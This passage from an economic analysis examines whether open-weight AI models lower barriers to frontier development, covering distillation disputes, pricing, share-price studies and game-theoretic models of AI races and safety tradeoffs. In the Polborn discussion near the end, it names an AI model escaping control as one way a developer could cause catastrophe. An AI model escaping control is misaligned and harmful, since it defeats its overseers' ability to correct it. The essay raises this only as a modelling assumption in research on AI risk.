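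Moonshot could have copied much of this from DeepSeek's papers without downloading its weights. The weights made the papers more credible because outsiders could confirm that the finished model performed well, which matters because many ideas that work in small models fail in large ones. But a developer that publishes weights without explaining its methods gives less help to anyone training from scratch. A rule against publishing weights would also still let newcomers copy methods from papers, unless it covered those too.

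### More creators and many more derivatives

Open releases have brought more organisations into model development. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Demirer and co-authors, which found that the number of creators of open-weight models had grown faster since 2023 than that of closed ones. This growth rate covers everyone who releases a model, so it doesn't show how many of the new creators trained from scratch or came near the frontier.

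A Hugging Face report from August 2026, which Constellation Research quotes, counts 151,448 models that people made by changing Alibaba's Qwen models, and 82,506 made from Google's. Users added 180 to 210 of these Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of the year, about 40,000 in all. Alibaba's own count is more than 300,000, according to Fortune (2026), perhaps because it includes models on other sites.

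Few models derived from Qwen's open weights could compete with a frontier developer's models. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), 28,531 of the Qwen derivatives, almost a fifth, are conversions to GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers. A conversion makes a model easier to use but no more capable. Many other derivatives are fine-tunes for one language or task. Across Hugging Face, 85.6% of models have fewer than 200 downloads.

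A typical derivative also depends on the developer of its base model. The maker of a Qwen derivative can cheaply improve it for one purpose, but to keep up in general ability, the maker has to wait for Alibaba to publish a better Qwen and then repeat the work. Composer 2 was technically a derivative too, but it differed from nearly all the others because Cursor used about three times as much compute on it as Moonshot had used on the base model.

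The AI Wire reports that most American open models with more than 100 billion parameters build on Chinese ones. Counting the developers of these derivatives as separate competitors would exaggerate how many organisations can produce such a large model on their own.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight model was on average four months behind the best closed one between January and late May 2026. The average gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated a gap of three months and about 7 points.

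For each day, Epoch AI takes the best open model available and finds the latest date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. The lag is the time between the two dates. Benchmark scores are noisy, so Epoch AI recalculates the index many times on random resamples of the results. It counts the open model as having caught up if that model beats the older leader in at least 5% of the resamples.

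This rule is generous, since a model can lose 95% of the comparisons and still count as level. If the open model must score higher, the average lag rises from four months to six. For example, Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6, which was above GPT-5's 150.0 but below the 153.5 that Gemini 3 Pro had reached in November 2025. By the stricter rule, K2.6 was therefore at least five months behind on the day it was released. The lag then grows daily until a better open model appears.

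yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, applied a similar rule to the Artificial Analysis index. In June Z AI's GLM-5.2 matched a score of 51 that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model by then scored 60, so a short lag in months went with a large gap in ability.

The lag is longer on some narrower tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the best open model is six to seven months behind in cybersecurity and about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

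| Test | Period in 2026 | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's general index, 5% rule | January to May | 4 months |
| Epoch AI's general index, higher score required | January to May | 6 months |
| Artificial Analysis index, GLM-5.2 only | June | 3.4 months |
| Epoch AI's furniture assembly test | September | about 7 months |
| Epoch AI's cybersecurity index | October | 6–7 months |

The general estimates probably understate how far open models lag behind the frontier. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. GLM-5.3's score fell sharply when Artificial Analysis revised its index in October, which fits this explanation. Leading companies also keep some of their best models unreleased, and an index can't include a model that nobody outside the company has tested. For 2026, six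 months seems a better working estimate of the lag than four.

Open models have nevertheless become much more useful. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, whereas Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. The claim about R1 is exaggerated, but the paper is right that newer open models can do more valuable work.

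### Catching up without taking the lead

*Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026) describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up", and the record so far supports this. The best open models come from China. In an Epoch AI comparison that ran to about the start of 2026, every model to take first place since 2023 was American, and Chinese models were seven months behind on average and never less than four.

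A simple model shows why copying might bring a developer close to the frontier but no further. Suppose the leader gains g points a month. A follower gains r points from its own research, plus a share k of the gap by copying what the leader or other developers have already worked out. The gap stops changing when the two gain at the same speed:

r + k × gap = g, so gap = (g − r)/k

Between August 2025 and April 2026, the top score on Epoch AI's index rose from 150.0 to 159.4, or about 1.1 points a month. If followers did no research of their own, a steady gap of 8 points would mean that copying closed about 14% of the gap each month. If easier copying doubled that rate, the gap would shrink to 4 points. Copying alone would never eliminate the gap, because a follower that had caught up would have nothing left to copy. To overtake the leader, a follower's progress from its own research (r) has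 to be faster than the leader's progress (g).

Open weights and published methods mainly raise k, while chips and good researchers raise r. Copying can also raise r, because a developer that gets a method for free can spend the money it saved on research. Leaders can use published methods too, which raises g.

The evidence doesn't prove that this keeps open developers behind. American export controls have also left Chinese developers with fewer advanced chips, so their r would have been low even if they had published nothing.

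The gap between open and closed models also reflects a selection effect, because a developer close to the lead has more to lose by giving its model away. Meta published its Llama weights through 2025 but kept Muse Spark closed in April 2026, when it was only two to four months behind the lead, depending on the version of Epoch AI's scores. Alibaba publishes many Qwen models but offered its largest model of 2025, Qwen3-Max, only as a paid service. If a developer that learned from open models took the lead, it might well do so with a closed model, and open models would still trail in the statistics.

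Moonshot is the best reason to doubt that followers must stay behind. In July, its Kimi K3 came closer to the lead than it would have by copying at the pace described above. But that was one release, and the leaders were well ahead again by autumn.

### The disputes over distillation

Some of the progress credited to open weights may have come from closed models. OpenAI said in early 2025 that it had seen signs that DeepSeek had distilled its models, and it repeated the accusation to a US congressional committee in February 2026. DeepSeek has said that its training text included web pages containing output from OpenAI's models, but that it didn't deliberately distil those models to build R1.

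Later that month Anthropic made a more detailed accusation, that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, in breach of its terms. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Outsiders can't check the attribution, because it rests on Anthropic's account records. Anthropic also competes with all three and supports tighter chip controls, which look more effective if Chinese progress came from copying.

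If the numbers are right, there were enough exchanges to matter for post-training, but far too few to replace the initial training. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to teach small open models to reason like R1, and Moonshot's alleged total is more than four times that. At an assumed 2,000 tokens each, all 16 million exchanges would come to 32 billion tokens, about 0.2% of the 15.5 trillion on which Moonshot first trained Kimi K2. DeepSeek's share is so small that it probably explains little of the company's progress, unless DeepSeek chose the questions very well.

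The compute estimates are consistent with newcomers getting a lot of outside help. DeepSeek-V3.2, trained with an estimated 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP, scored 146.5 on Epoch AI's index in December 2025. Five months earlier, xAI's Grok 4 had scored 147.4 with about 120 times as much training compute, though Epoch AI calls that estimate speculative. Better methods, distillation, tuning to public benchmarks and wasteful training at xAI could each explain some of the difference, but outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

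The effect of restricting open weights depends on which models the followers learned from. If they learned mostly from closed models, a ban on publishing weights would hardly slow them, while better detection of fraudulent accounts might. Blocking those accounts would achieve little if the followers learned mostly from each other's open models. R1's licence allows distillation, and its full reasoning was visible at a time when OpenAI hid the reasoning of its own models. With R1 available, newcomers no longer had to break anyone's terms of service to learn from a good model.

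## Do open weights make the frontier less worth reaching?

Open weights can also discourage companies from trying to reach the frontier. A free model that is nearly as good as the best one pushes prices down and gives companies something to adapt instead of training their own. This price pressure is fairly well documented, and it seems to do the most harm to developers that sell only models. Only a few companies are known to have stopped training their own models and switched to free ones.

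### Train or adapt?

Suppose a software company needs a model for its product. It can train one for $100 million and expects to earn $160 million from it after running costs. Or it can rent a closed model from a leading developer, spend $10 million adapting it, and earn $30 million after paying the developer's fees.

Then another developer publishes a free model nearly as good as the one the company was planning. Customers now have an alternative, so the company would have to cut its prices and would earn only $130 million from training its own model. But adapting the published model would bring in $50 million, because the company would pay no fees to use it.

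| Choice | Earnings ($m) | Cost ($m) | Profit ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the release: train | 160 | 100 | 60 |
| Before the release: adapt a rented model | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| After the release: train | 130 | 100 | 30 |
| After the release: adapt the free model | 50 | 10 | 40 |

The company used to prefer training and now prefers adapting, because prices fell and the free model's licence allows commercial use. Training would still have come out ahead by 30 to 20 if prices had fallen but the licence had ruled out commercial use, and by 60 to 40 if the licence had allowed it but prices had held.

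Published methods could reverse the result again. If the company learned from the release how to train its own model for $85 million, training would earn $45 million, more than adapting would. So the same release can add one developer and remove another, depending on whether it affects a company's costs or its earnings more.

The effect of open weights on the whole market depends on how firms compete. In the earlier fixed-cost example, a market worth 100 held five firms. If free models took 40% of customers' spending, it would hold only three. But if firms compete on quality, they would spend 40% less on improving quality, and the market would hold as many firms as before.

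### What free models do to prices

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares the prices of two Chinese open models with those of their closed rivals. In January 2025, DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview. Other companies could host R1 too, so nobody could charge much more for it than the cost of renting the chips.

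Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, was much less of a bargain. It cost $15 per million output tokens, half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol, but it used so many tokens that a typical task cost only somewhat less than with Sol and far more than with Grok 4.5. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, so presumably few companies have the hardware to host it and undercut Moonshot.

Developers also have little time to earn back what they spent on training. *Who Will Make Money on AI?*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that within a few months of a leading model's release, customers can usually get a better closed model or a comparable free one. If a model cost $600 million to train and free models take six months to catch up, the developer has to earn $100 million a month to recover that in time, or $150 million a month if they take four.

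Customers still pay much more for closed models. OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers can easily switch between models. A study that Taboga cites found that closed models handled about 80% of its tokens between May and September 2025, at an average of $1.86 per million, against $0.23 for open ones. The closed share has fallen sharply since then. The table shows Taboga's estimates of weekly use, with the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI counted separately.

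| Week beginning | Four US leaders' closed models (trillion tokens) | All other models (trillion tokens) | Four leaders' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 4.61 | 2.88 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 13.19 | 44.81 | 23% |

Use of the leaders' models nearly tripled in the first half of 2026, even as their share of use fell sharply. The leaders' share of spending is probably much higher than 23%. At 2025 average prices, they would still have taken about 70% of spending in July. OpenRouter's data also leaves out customers who buy directly from a developer, and those who choose a marketplace are likely to care more than most about price.

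Taboga attributes the leaders' resilience to what they sell along with the model: tools, fast servers, support, and a contract that a bank's lawyers will accept. Customers who leave also have to rebuild their systems, though some leave anyway. Lindy, a start-up, reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars.

### Why give a model away?

A company can profit from a free model if it sells something that people need in order to use it. Nvidia publishes its Nemotron models, some of them with their training data and recipes, and sells the chips that run them. Alibaba gives away Qwen and charges for hosting it. Both companies benefit from low model prices if those prices lead people to use more chips or cloud services.

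Foreign sales are another motive for releasing weights, especially for Chinese developers. Many American companies would hesitate to send customer data to a server in China, but they can run a downloaded model on their own machines. In a joint report published in November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees describe this as deliberate state policy (House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China, 2026). They quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who want to combine cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". According to the chairs, state funds and subsidised computing help the developers bear heavy losses in the meantime.

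The USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, suggests a further motive. Cheap models spread through Chinese factories and logistics, and data from their use can improve later models. This helps a developer only if the factories share their data, since a downloaded model doesn't send data back to its developer by itself.

A follower may also publish its model to weaken a leader. If the model would sell badly, the follower gives up little, while the leader has to cut prices and has less money for its next model. In *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), Mark Montgomery, a security expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, says that China is using state money and free models to kill competition. The losses fit his reading, but they also fit an ordinary start-up's attempt to grow. The motive is hard to show, because a developer that only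 wanted users would also publish its model.

It's unclear whether developers can earn enough from open models to cover the cost of training them. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, found that Chinese developers were trying various ways to make money from open models, with uncertain long-term prospects.

### How open should a developer be?

The theory by Xu and colleagues also gives the exact conditions under which a developer publishes less to keep a customer from switching to an entrant. The incumbent developer chooses a high or low fee per use, w, and a level of openness, η (eta), which covers weights, documentation and tools. The customer, called the deployer, earns θ (theta) per use and decides how much effort, Q, to put into adapting the model. More effort makes a better product, which people use more, so Q also measures use.

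cost of adapting = c × Q²/(1 + η)

Openness makes adapting cheaper, and the deployer's best choice is

Q = (1 + η) × (θ − w)/(2c)

In the second period an entrant offers a rival model at the low fee. The deployer's experience with the incumbent's model divides the cost of adapting it again by 1 + kQ, where k measures how useful that experience is. What the incumbent published divides the cost of adapting the entrant's model by 1 + η. If both developers charge the low fee, the deployer stays with the incumbent only if

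kQ ≥ η

The incumbent can either publish everything, charge the high fee and let the deployer leave, or hold something back to keep the deployer. The table uses one of Xu and colleagues' numerical examples, with θ = 5, c = 1, fees of 2.5 and 0.5, and a maximum openness of 1.5.

| Value of experience, k | First-period fee | Openness | Deployer's second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.192 | High | 1.5 | Entrant's |
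| 0.192 to 0.237 | High | 0.32 to 0.42 | Incumbent's |
| 0.237 to 0.267 | Low | 1.14 to 1.5 | Incumbent's |

Openness therefore falls and then rises as experience becomes more valuable. In the middle range, the incumbent publishes less in order to keep the deployer. In the top range, it cuts its fee so that the deployer builds up a lot of experience, which lets the incumbent publish more. A law requiring full openness can backfire in the top range, because the incumbent could no longer keep the deployer and would go back to the high fee.

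In an extension, the entrant has to pay to enter. With the same numbers, it would earn 2.8 before that cost if the incumbent published nothing, and 7.0 if it published everything. If entry costs 5, the incumbent limits its openness to 0.78, just low enough to keep the entrant out.

Openness encourages entry in this theory but discouraged training in the software company's case. The difference comes from two assumptions. Xu and colleagues take the quality of both models as given, so nobody has to decide whether to train one. They also assume the incumbent can charge for each use, however open its model is. Alibaba can do this to some extent with Qwen, but other hosts can undercut its price once the weights are public. The theory is more useful for explaining why an incumbent might stop publishing its weights than for predicting how many developers will train from scratch.

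### What share prices show

If free models make the frontier less profitable, share prices might fall when one comes out. An event study measures the price change over a short window around the news. Taboga ran event studies for R1 and Kimi K3, using closing prices on the first and last day of each window.

| | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
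| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | no price | −17.1% |
| Zhipu (Z AI) | no price | −35.1% |

The overall market fell by almost the same amount after R1 and K3, but different companies lost the most. R1 came with reports of very cheap training, so investors worried about demand for chips. K3 came with no such reports, and the worst losses were at two other Chinese developers, including Zhipu, which had the best open model until K3 overtook it. Alibaba also publishes its models but has other businesses, and its shares hardly moved.

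This pattern fits the idea that a new open model hurts specialist developers most. But it comes from two events, and Taboga didn't adjust the returns for other news. Both windows fell in an earnings season, and the second also overlapped with a drop in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Moonshot had promised K3's weights but not yet released them, so investors may have been reacting to a strong new rival as much as to a free model.

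Björkegren looked for a more general pattern in 47 releases from late 2022 to 2025, 23 of them open and 24 closed, using a window from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after. The clearest result was for 30-year US government bonds, whose yields fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around closed releases and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 around open ones. One possible explanation is that open models lead more firms to borrow and invest, but there are many others.

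The results for share prices are much weaker. In 2023 and 2024, shares in Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Google and Amazon all did worse around open releases than around closed ones. With the 2025 releases included, the difference became slightly positive for Google and Amazon, and many of the estimates were not statistically significant. The windows around releases also overlap heavily, totaling 1,457 trading days, about twice as many as the period contained. The results therefore depend on Björkegren's assumption that the effects of different releases add up.

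Big stock price falls like the one after R1 are probably unusual. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) covers 29 releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and finds that companies more exposed to AI did better than less exposed ones around the release dates, but it doesn't separate open releases from closed ones.

None of these studies measures what a new developer could expect to earn. They mostly cover very large companies with many other businesses, and a start-up that hasn't trained its first model has no share price for them to study.

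### Developers that stopped, and publishers that closed

01.AI, a Beijing start-up, had trained respected open models, but in early 2025 it gave up on training very large ones and began selling business software built on DeepSeek's models. Character.ai also stopped building its own large models after its 2024 deal with Google. Both companies had complained about the cost of training, so they might have stopped even without a good free model, though having one made it easier to stay in business afterwards.

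Cursor did the reverse, adapting Kimi first and then training from scratch with SpaceXAI, so adapting only postponed training. The companies that matter most to this question are those that looked at the free models and never started training, but nobody keeps a list of them.

Policy changes by open publishers are easier to trace. Meta kept Muse Spark closed even though, by 2024, users had downloaded its Llama models nearly 350 million times. OpenAI published the weights of GPT-1, released GPT-2 in stages and kept GPT-3 closed. In August 2025 it released open weights again with gpt-oss, a pair of smaller models, but kept its best models closed.

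Chinese developers have also begun to restrict access to their models. The House chairs report that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. If this continues, newcomers will face less competition from free models but will also have weaker models to build on.

### American companies and Chinese models

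The House chairs' investigation gives the most detailed account of how American companies use these models. It took seven months and focused on Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Cursor's maker, Anysphere. The three companies handed over documents and briefed the committees' staff.

Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One helps answer about 80,000 messages a day from guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash has used 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one of them could take six months, but said it could replace most of the others almost immediately.

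According to the chairs' report, as covered in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Chinese models made up 41% of downloads over a year on the main site for open models. The report also cites a recent independent ranking in which the best American open model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. The chairs conclude that companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best, and because no American developer offers a free model that matches them.

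The chairs want the government to restrict these models, and they chose companies already known to use them, so the three cases don't show how common the practice is. Download counts are also a poor measure of use, since one company may download a model many times and never use it.

The cases also provide little evidence about whether companies adapt open models instead of training their own. Airbnb and DoorDash were never likely to become frontier developers. Without Qwen or Kimi, they would probably have paid for more use of closed models or used a weaker American open one. DoorDash still uses closed models. Quartz (2026) reports that DoorDash uses Kimi K2.6 for its lower-level AI work, and that its researchers also praised Anthropic's Fable 5. The price effect applies here too, because these companies' choices reduce what American developers can earn.

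They do little for the Chinese developers' income either. Airbnb and DoorDash both told the committees that they had paid the developers nothing.

### Who is squeezed, and what the leaders spend

Developers with a model close to the frontier and no other business are under the most pressure. Zhipu and MiniMax are both in this position, and because they publish their models, each has to compete with the other's free ones. Many government-backed newcomers will be in the same position. A Korean or European start-up whose model is a year behind the best one has to persuade customers to choose it over a free Chinese model that is only six months behind.

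Investors haven't given up on such companies, though. After K3's release, Moonshot was reportedly seeking a stock market listing at a value of about $30 billion, a hundred times its annual revenue of $300 million. Customers were willing to pay even though Moonshot had promised to give the model away, and the company had to stop taking new subscribers for a time because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them.

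The leaders have raised their spending since R1. According to CNAS, the largest US technology firms planned to invest $660 billion in 2026, more than investors had expected. Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to $82 billion a year later. Some of that money pays for serving customers instead of training, and the leaders might have spent even more if there had been no free models.

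Taboga's explanation is that cheaper AI led people to use far more of it, just as free server software in the 1990s helped create a much larger market for paid databases and cloud computing. If so, free models have taken a growing share of the market, but the market has grown fast enough to give the leaders more to spend on quality. This makes entry especially hard, because free models limit what a newcomer can charge while the cost of catching up with the leaders keeps rising.

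## Does one more competitor make the others go faster?

If a policy brings one more developer to the frontier, the developers already there could speed up, carry on as before, or give up. Economists first studied this question in patent races, where several firms look for the same invention and the first to find it takes the whole reward. Later models add the risk of a disaster that hurts everyone, which changes some of the answers.

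### Races for a patent

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, studied a race between identical firms. Each firm spends an amount x at the start, which buys it a discovery rate h, roughly its chance of success in a year. The first to succeed wins a prize worth V. If H is the sum of all the firms' rates and r is the interest rate, each firm expects

profit = V × h/(H + r) − x

In this model of a research race, a new rival makes the other firms less likely to win but doesn't make their research any cheaper. If at least two firms are already racing, each additional rival therefore leads the others to spend less. The discovery still comes sooner, because the newcomer's research more than makes up for their cuts.

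Lee and Wilde (1980) changed one assumption in a reformulation of Loury's paper. Their firms pay x every year and stop paying as soon as anyone wins. Leaving out any fixed cost, each firm expects

profit = (V × h − x)/(H + r)

Now a new rival shortens the race, which reduces how much each firm expects to spend as well as the prize it expects to win. A firm with few rivals can search slowly and cheaply, since the prize will probably still be there next year. That becomes less likely as more rivals join, so each firm spends at a higher rate to search faster.

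The table compares the two versions for a prize of 100, an interest rate of 10% and a discovery rate of √x/10 a year.

| Firms | Loury: spending per firm | Loury: expected months to discovery | Lee and Wilde: yearly spending per firm | Lee and Wilde: expected months to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.3 | 17 | 12.9 | 17 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 12 | 16.7 | 10 |
| 4 | 8.9 | 10 | 18.7 | 7 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 9 | 20.0 | 5 |

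For AI developers, chips and data centres are mostly up-front costs, while salaries and rented computing are running costs, so theory doesn't settle whether a new rival makes each of the others spend more. In both versions, adding a fifth firm brings the discovery forward by one to two months, much less than adding a third does.

Adding competitors can push firms further above the speed they would choose together, even while each firm spends less. In Loury's version of the example, two firms that decided together would each spend 4 and expect to wait 30 months. Five firms that decided together would each spend 1.3 and expect to wait 21 months. Competition makes two firms about 1.8 times as fast as they would jointly choose to be, and five firms 2.4 times as fast.

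The calculation treats each firm's luck as independent of the others'. But AI developers read the same papers and try similar methods, so another developer probably adds less speed than the table suggests.

### Close rivals and distant ones

In these patent races, no firm is ahead until one wins. In *Competition and innovation*, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) let firms lead or lag, and found that competition then makes some firms innovate more and others less.

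Fiercer competition gives level firms more reason to innovate and laggards less, because a firm's incentive is the difference between what it would earn after innovating and what it earns now. Suppose two level firms each earn 10 under weak competition and 2 under fierce competition, while a firm that is clearly ahead earns 20 in either case. Fiercer competition then raises a level firm's gain from pulling ahead from 10 to 18. But for a laggard that earns nothing now and could at best draw level, the gain from innovating falls from 10 to 2.

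Together these effects produce an inverted U, in which innovation first rises with competition and then falls. Aghion and colleagues found this pattern in British firms' US patents. The curve was steeper in industries where firms were closer together technologically. The average technology gap between leaders and followers also grew with competition, as the theory predicts.

This is only loose evidence about AI, because the study measured competition by profit margins rather than by the number of firms, and innovation by patents, which are a poor guide to how fast a developer trains its next model. The reasoning about how far apart competitors are applies better to AI. A new developer level with Anthropic or OpenAI would give both a reason to hurry, whereas one a year behind is more likely to become discouraged itself.

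### Giving up safety to win

Speed is a problem mainly if developers sacrifice safety to gain it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that tradeoff. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI, which works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

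A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Dropping all precautions helps a team as much as one extra point of capability, so when μ is 5, recklessness can rarely make up for a lack of skill.

The simplest case is one in which no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. The cost is a slightly greater chance of disaster if it wins, which happens with probability 1/n. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

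s = μ/(e × n), up to a maximum of 1

Adding teams reduces safety, because a team that will probably lose has less reason to worry about what would happen if it won.

Teams that know their own capability take more risks when they are weak. If every team knows every other's capability, the leader lowers its safety just enough that overtaking isn't worthwhile for the runner-up. The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas with enmity at 0.5.

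| Teams | μ = 1, nobody knows anything | μ = 1, each knows its own | μ = 1, all know everything | μ = 5, each knows its own | μ = 5, all know everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% | 3.0% | 10% |
| 3 | 33% | 63% | 53% | 1.6% | 14% |
| 4 | 50% | 68% | 61% | 1.3% | 18% |
| 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% | 1.3% | 22% |

Extra teams nearly always add danger. The exception is the column where skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams cut corners there, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. But adding a sixth team would raise the risk to 1.7%.

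Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams are always safest when they know nothing, because a team that can see a rival just behind it knows exactly when cutting corners is worthwhile. This result assumes that each team chooses its safety level once and cannot change it. If developers can watch each other and respond, information can also help them to hold back.

### Speed and safety from the same budget

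Leading developers can't always respond to a new rival by buying more chips, because there may be none for sale, but they can still move chips and staff from safety to speed. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models this choice. Firms in the model race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats people at a wide range of mental tasks, and divide scarce resources between speed and safety.

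If the same total resources are spread over more firms, each puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster. To see why, suppose a firm's chance of being first is its share of the industry's total speed. A firm with one equal rival that goes 10% faster improves its chance by about 5%, because its own speed is already half of the total. With four equal rivals, the improvement is about 8%. If the firm wins, the danger from neglecting safety is the same in both cases, so the firm with more rivals has more reason to choose speed.

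Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that firms can expect to gain from AGI below a critical market size, but that above it they race even though they expect to lose.

A example with made-up numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose winning is worth 100, every firm loses 100 in a disaster, and the chance of disaster is 10%. With four equal firms, each can expect 22.5 from the prize and a loss of 10 from disaster. With ten, the expected prize is only 9, so all ten would be better off if nobody built AGI. But a firm that quit would give up its 9 and still face the expected loss of 10. In the real model, the danger also grows with the number of firms, so it would take fewer firms to make them all worse off. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar trap, in which rivals undervalue waiting because they fear coming second.

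A compute subsidy that gives every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. With few firms, it can also make AGI safer when it arrives, but with more firms than the critical size, it makes AGI more dangerous.

A likely reason is that the value firms place on delay depends on whether they expect to gain or lose from AGI. When they expect to gain, they hurry partly because they are impatient. Extra resources bring AGI closer anyway, so they gain less by rushing and can do more safety work. When they expect to lose, they value delay, which restrains them a little. Extra resources weaken that restraint, because AGI will now come soon whatever any one firm does.

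In an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work, Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they can pursue both safety and new capabilities. Using compute grants to add a competitor is nearly the opposite approach. A grant to a newcomer increases the industry's total resources but divides them among more firms, and these two changes may have opposite effects on safety.

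### A cautious public developer

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a new competitor can help if it is publicly funded and puts safety before speed. It might arrive first with a safer system, and its presence can also make private developers more careful. A private firm that makes a believable promise to go slowly has the same effect on its rivals, since they then have less to fear from slowing down.

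The benefit arises only under some of the model's conditions, and some of the requirements seem hard to meet. For example, a public developer must have a serious chance of being first, or the others will ignore it. The Harris School says Switzerland is advancing a similar idea, but the Swiss model, Apertus, was far from the frontier.

The public developer also has to stay cautious when it falls behind. A developer in an elimination contest like South Korea's has the same reasons to hurry as a private one, and perhaps more, because it could lose all its chips if it misses a deadline.

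### When two competitors are the worst number

A year before the joint paper, Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025) reached almost the opposite conclusion about the number of developers. In its model, a second developer creates the danger, and further ones usually reduce it.

Every developer ends up with a product and chooses how far to loosen its restrictions. A looser product competes better, but if any product passes some unknown limit, everyone suffers a catastrophe. The danger to everyone therefore depends on the most reckless developer. A more careful developer loses sales without making anyone safer, so all of them end up equally loose.

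How loose depends on the pressure to gain an edge:

pressure = α × π × (N − 1)/(N × (N + π))

Here N is the number of developers, α is how strongly a better product affects who wins, and π is the value of winning divided by the harm of a catastrophe. The developers stop loosening when loosening by another 1% would reduce everyone's chance of survival by at least this percentage.

With α at 1 and π at 0.5, the pressure is 0.100 for two developers, 0.095 for three and 0.073 for five. It falls because a slight edge is less likely to decide who wins when there are more rivals. Under the formula, two is the worst number only if the gain from winning is smaller than the loss from a catastrophe. If the gain is three times the loss, three developers are worse than two.

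Polborn and Armstrong and colleagues disagree because their models differ on whose carelessness can do harm. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team's poor safety matters only if that team wins, so a team with a small chance of winning can neglect it. In Polborn's model, a developer can cause a catastrophe without winning. Polborn's assumption fits an accident during testing, or an AI model that escapes control, better than it fits a race to one decisive system.

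In Polborn's model, a newcomer's attitude toward winning also matters more than its presence. Only the developer that cares most about winning affects the outcome. If two developers have π at 0.5 and a third joins with the same attitude, the pressure falls slightly. If the third has π at 1, the pressure rises from 0.100 to 0.167, and the two existing developers also become more reckless.

### When rivals can hold back

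In the models so far, developers choose once. In two papers by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, developers can watch each other and react, which makes restraint possible without a treaty or a law.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that improve their technology at a steady speed until they decide to stop for good. Pushing the frontier further risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, both eventually stop, because a firm that stops knows its rival will see this and soon have no reason to continue.

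Two active rivals still go further than a firm without a real competitor would. In one of the paper's examples, a firm's profits depend partly on its own technology and partly on its market share. With the paper's figures, a firm whose rival never got started would stop at a technology level of 1.9, while two active rivals could go as far as 3.5.

Fudenberg and Koh note that the argument for this upper limit also works with more than two firms. Applying it to the same example puts the limit at 3.9 for three firms, 4.1 for four and 4.3 for five. So each additional competitor raises the limit on how far the frontier can go into danger, but by less than the one before.

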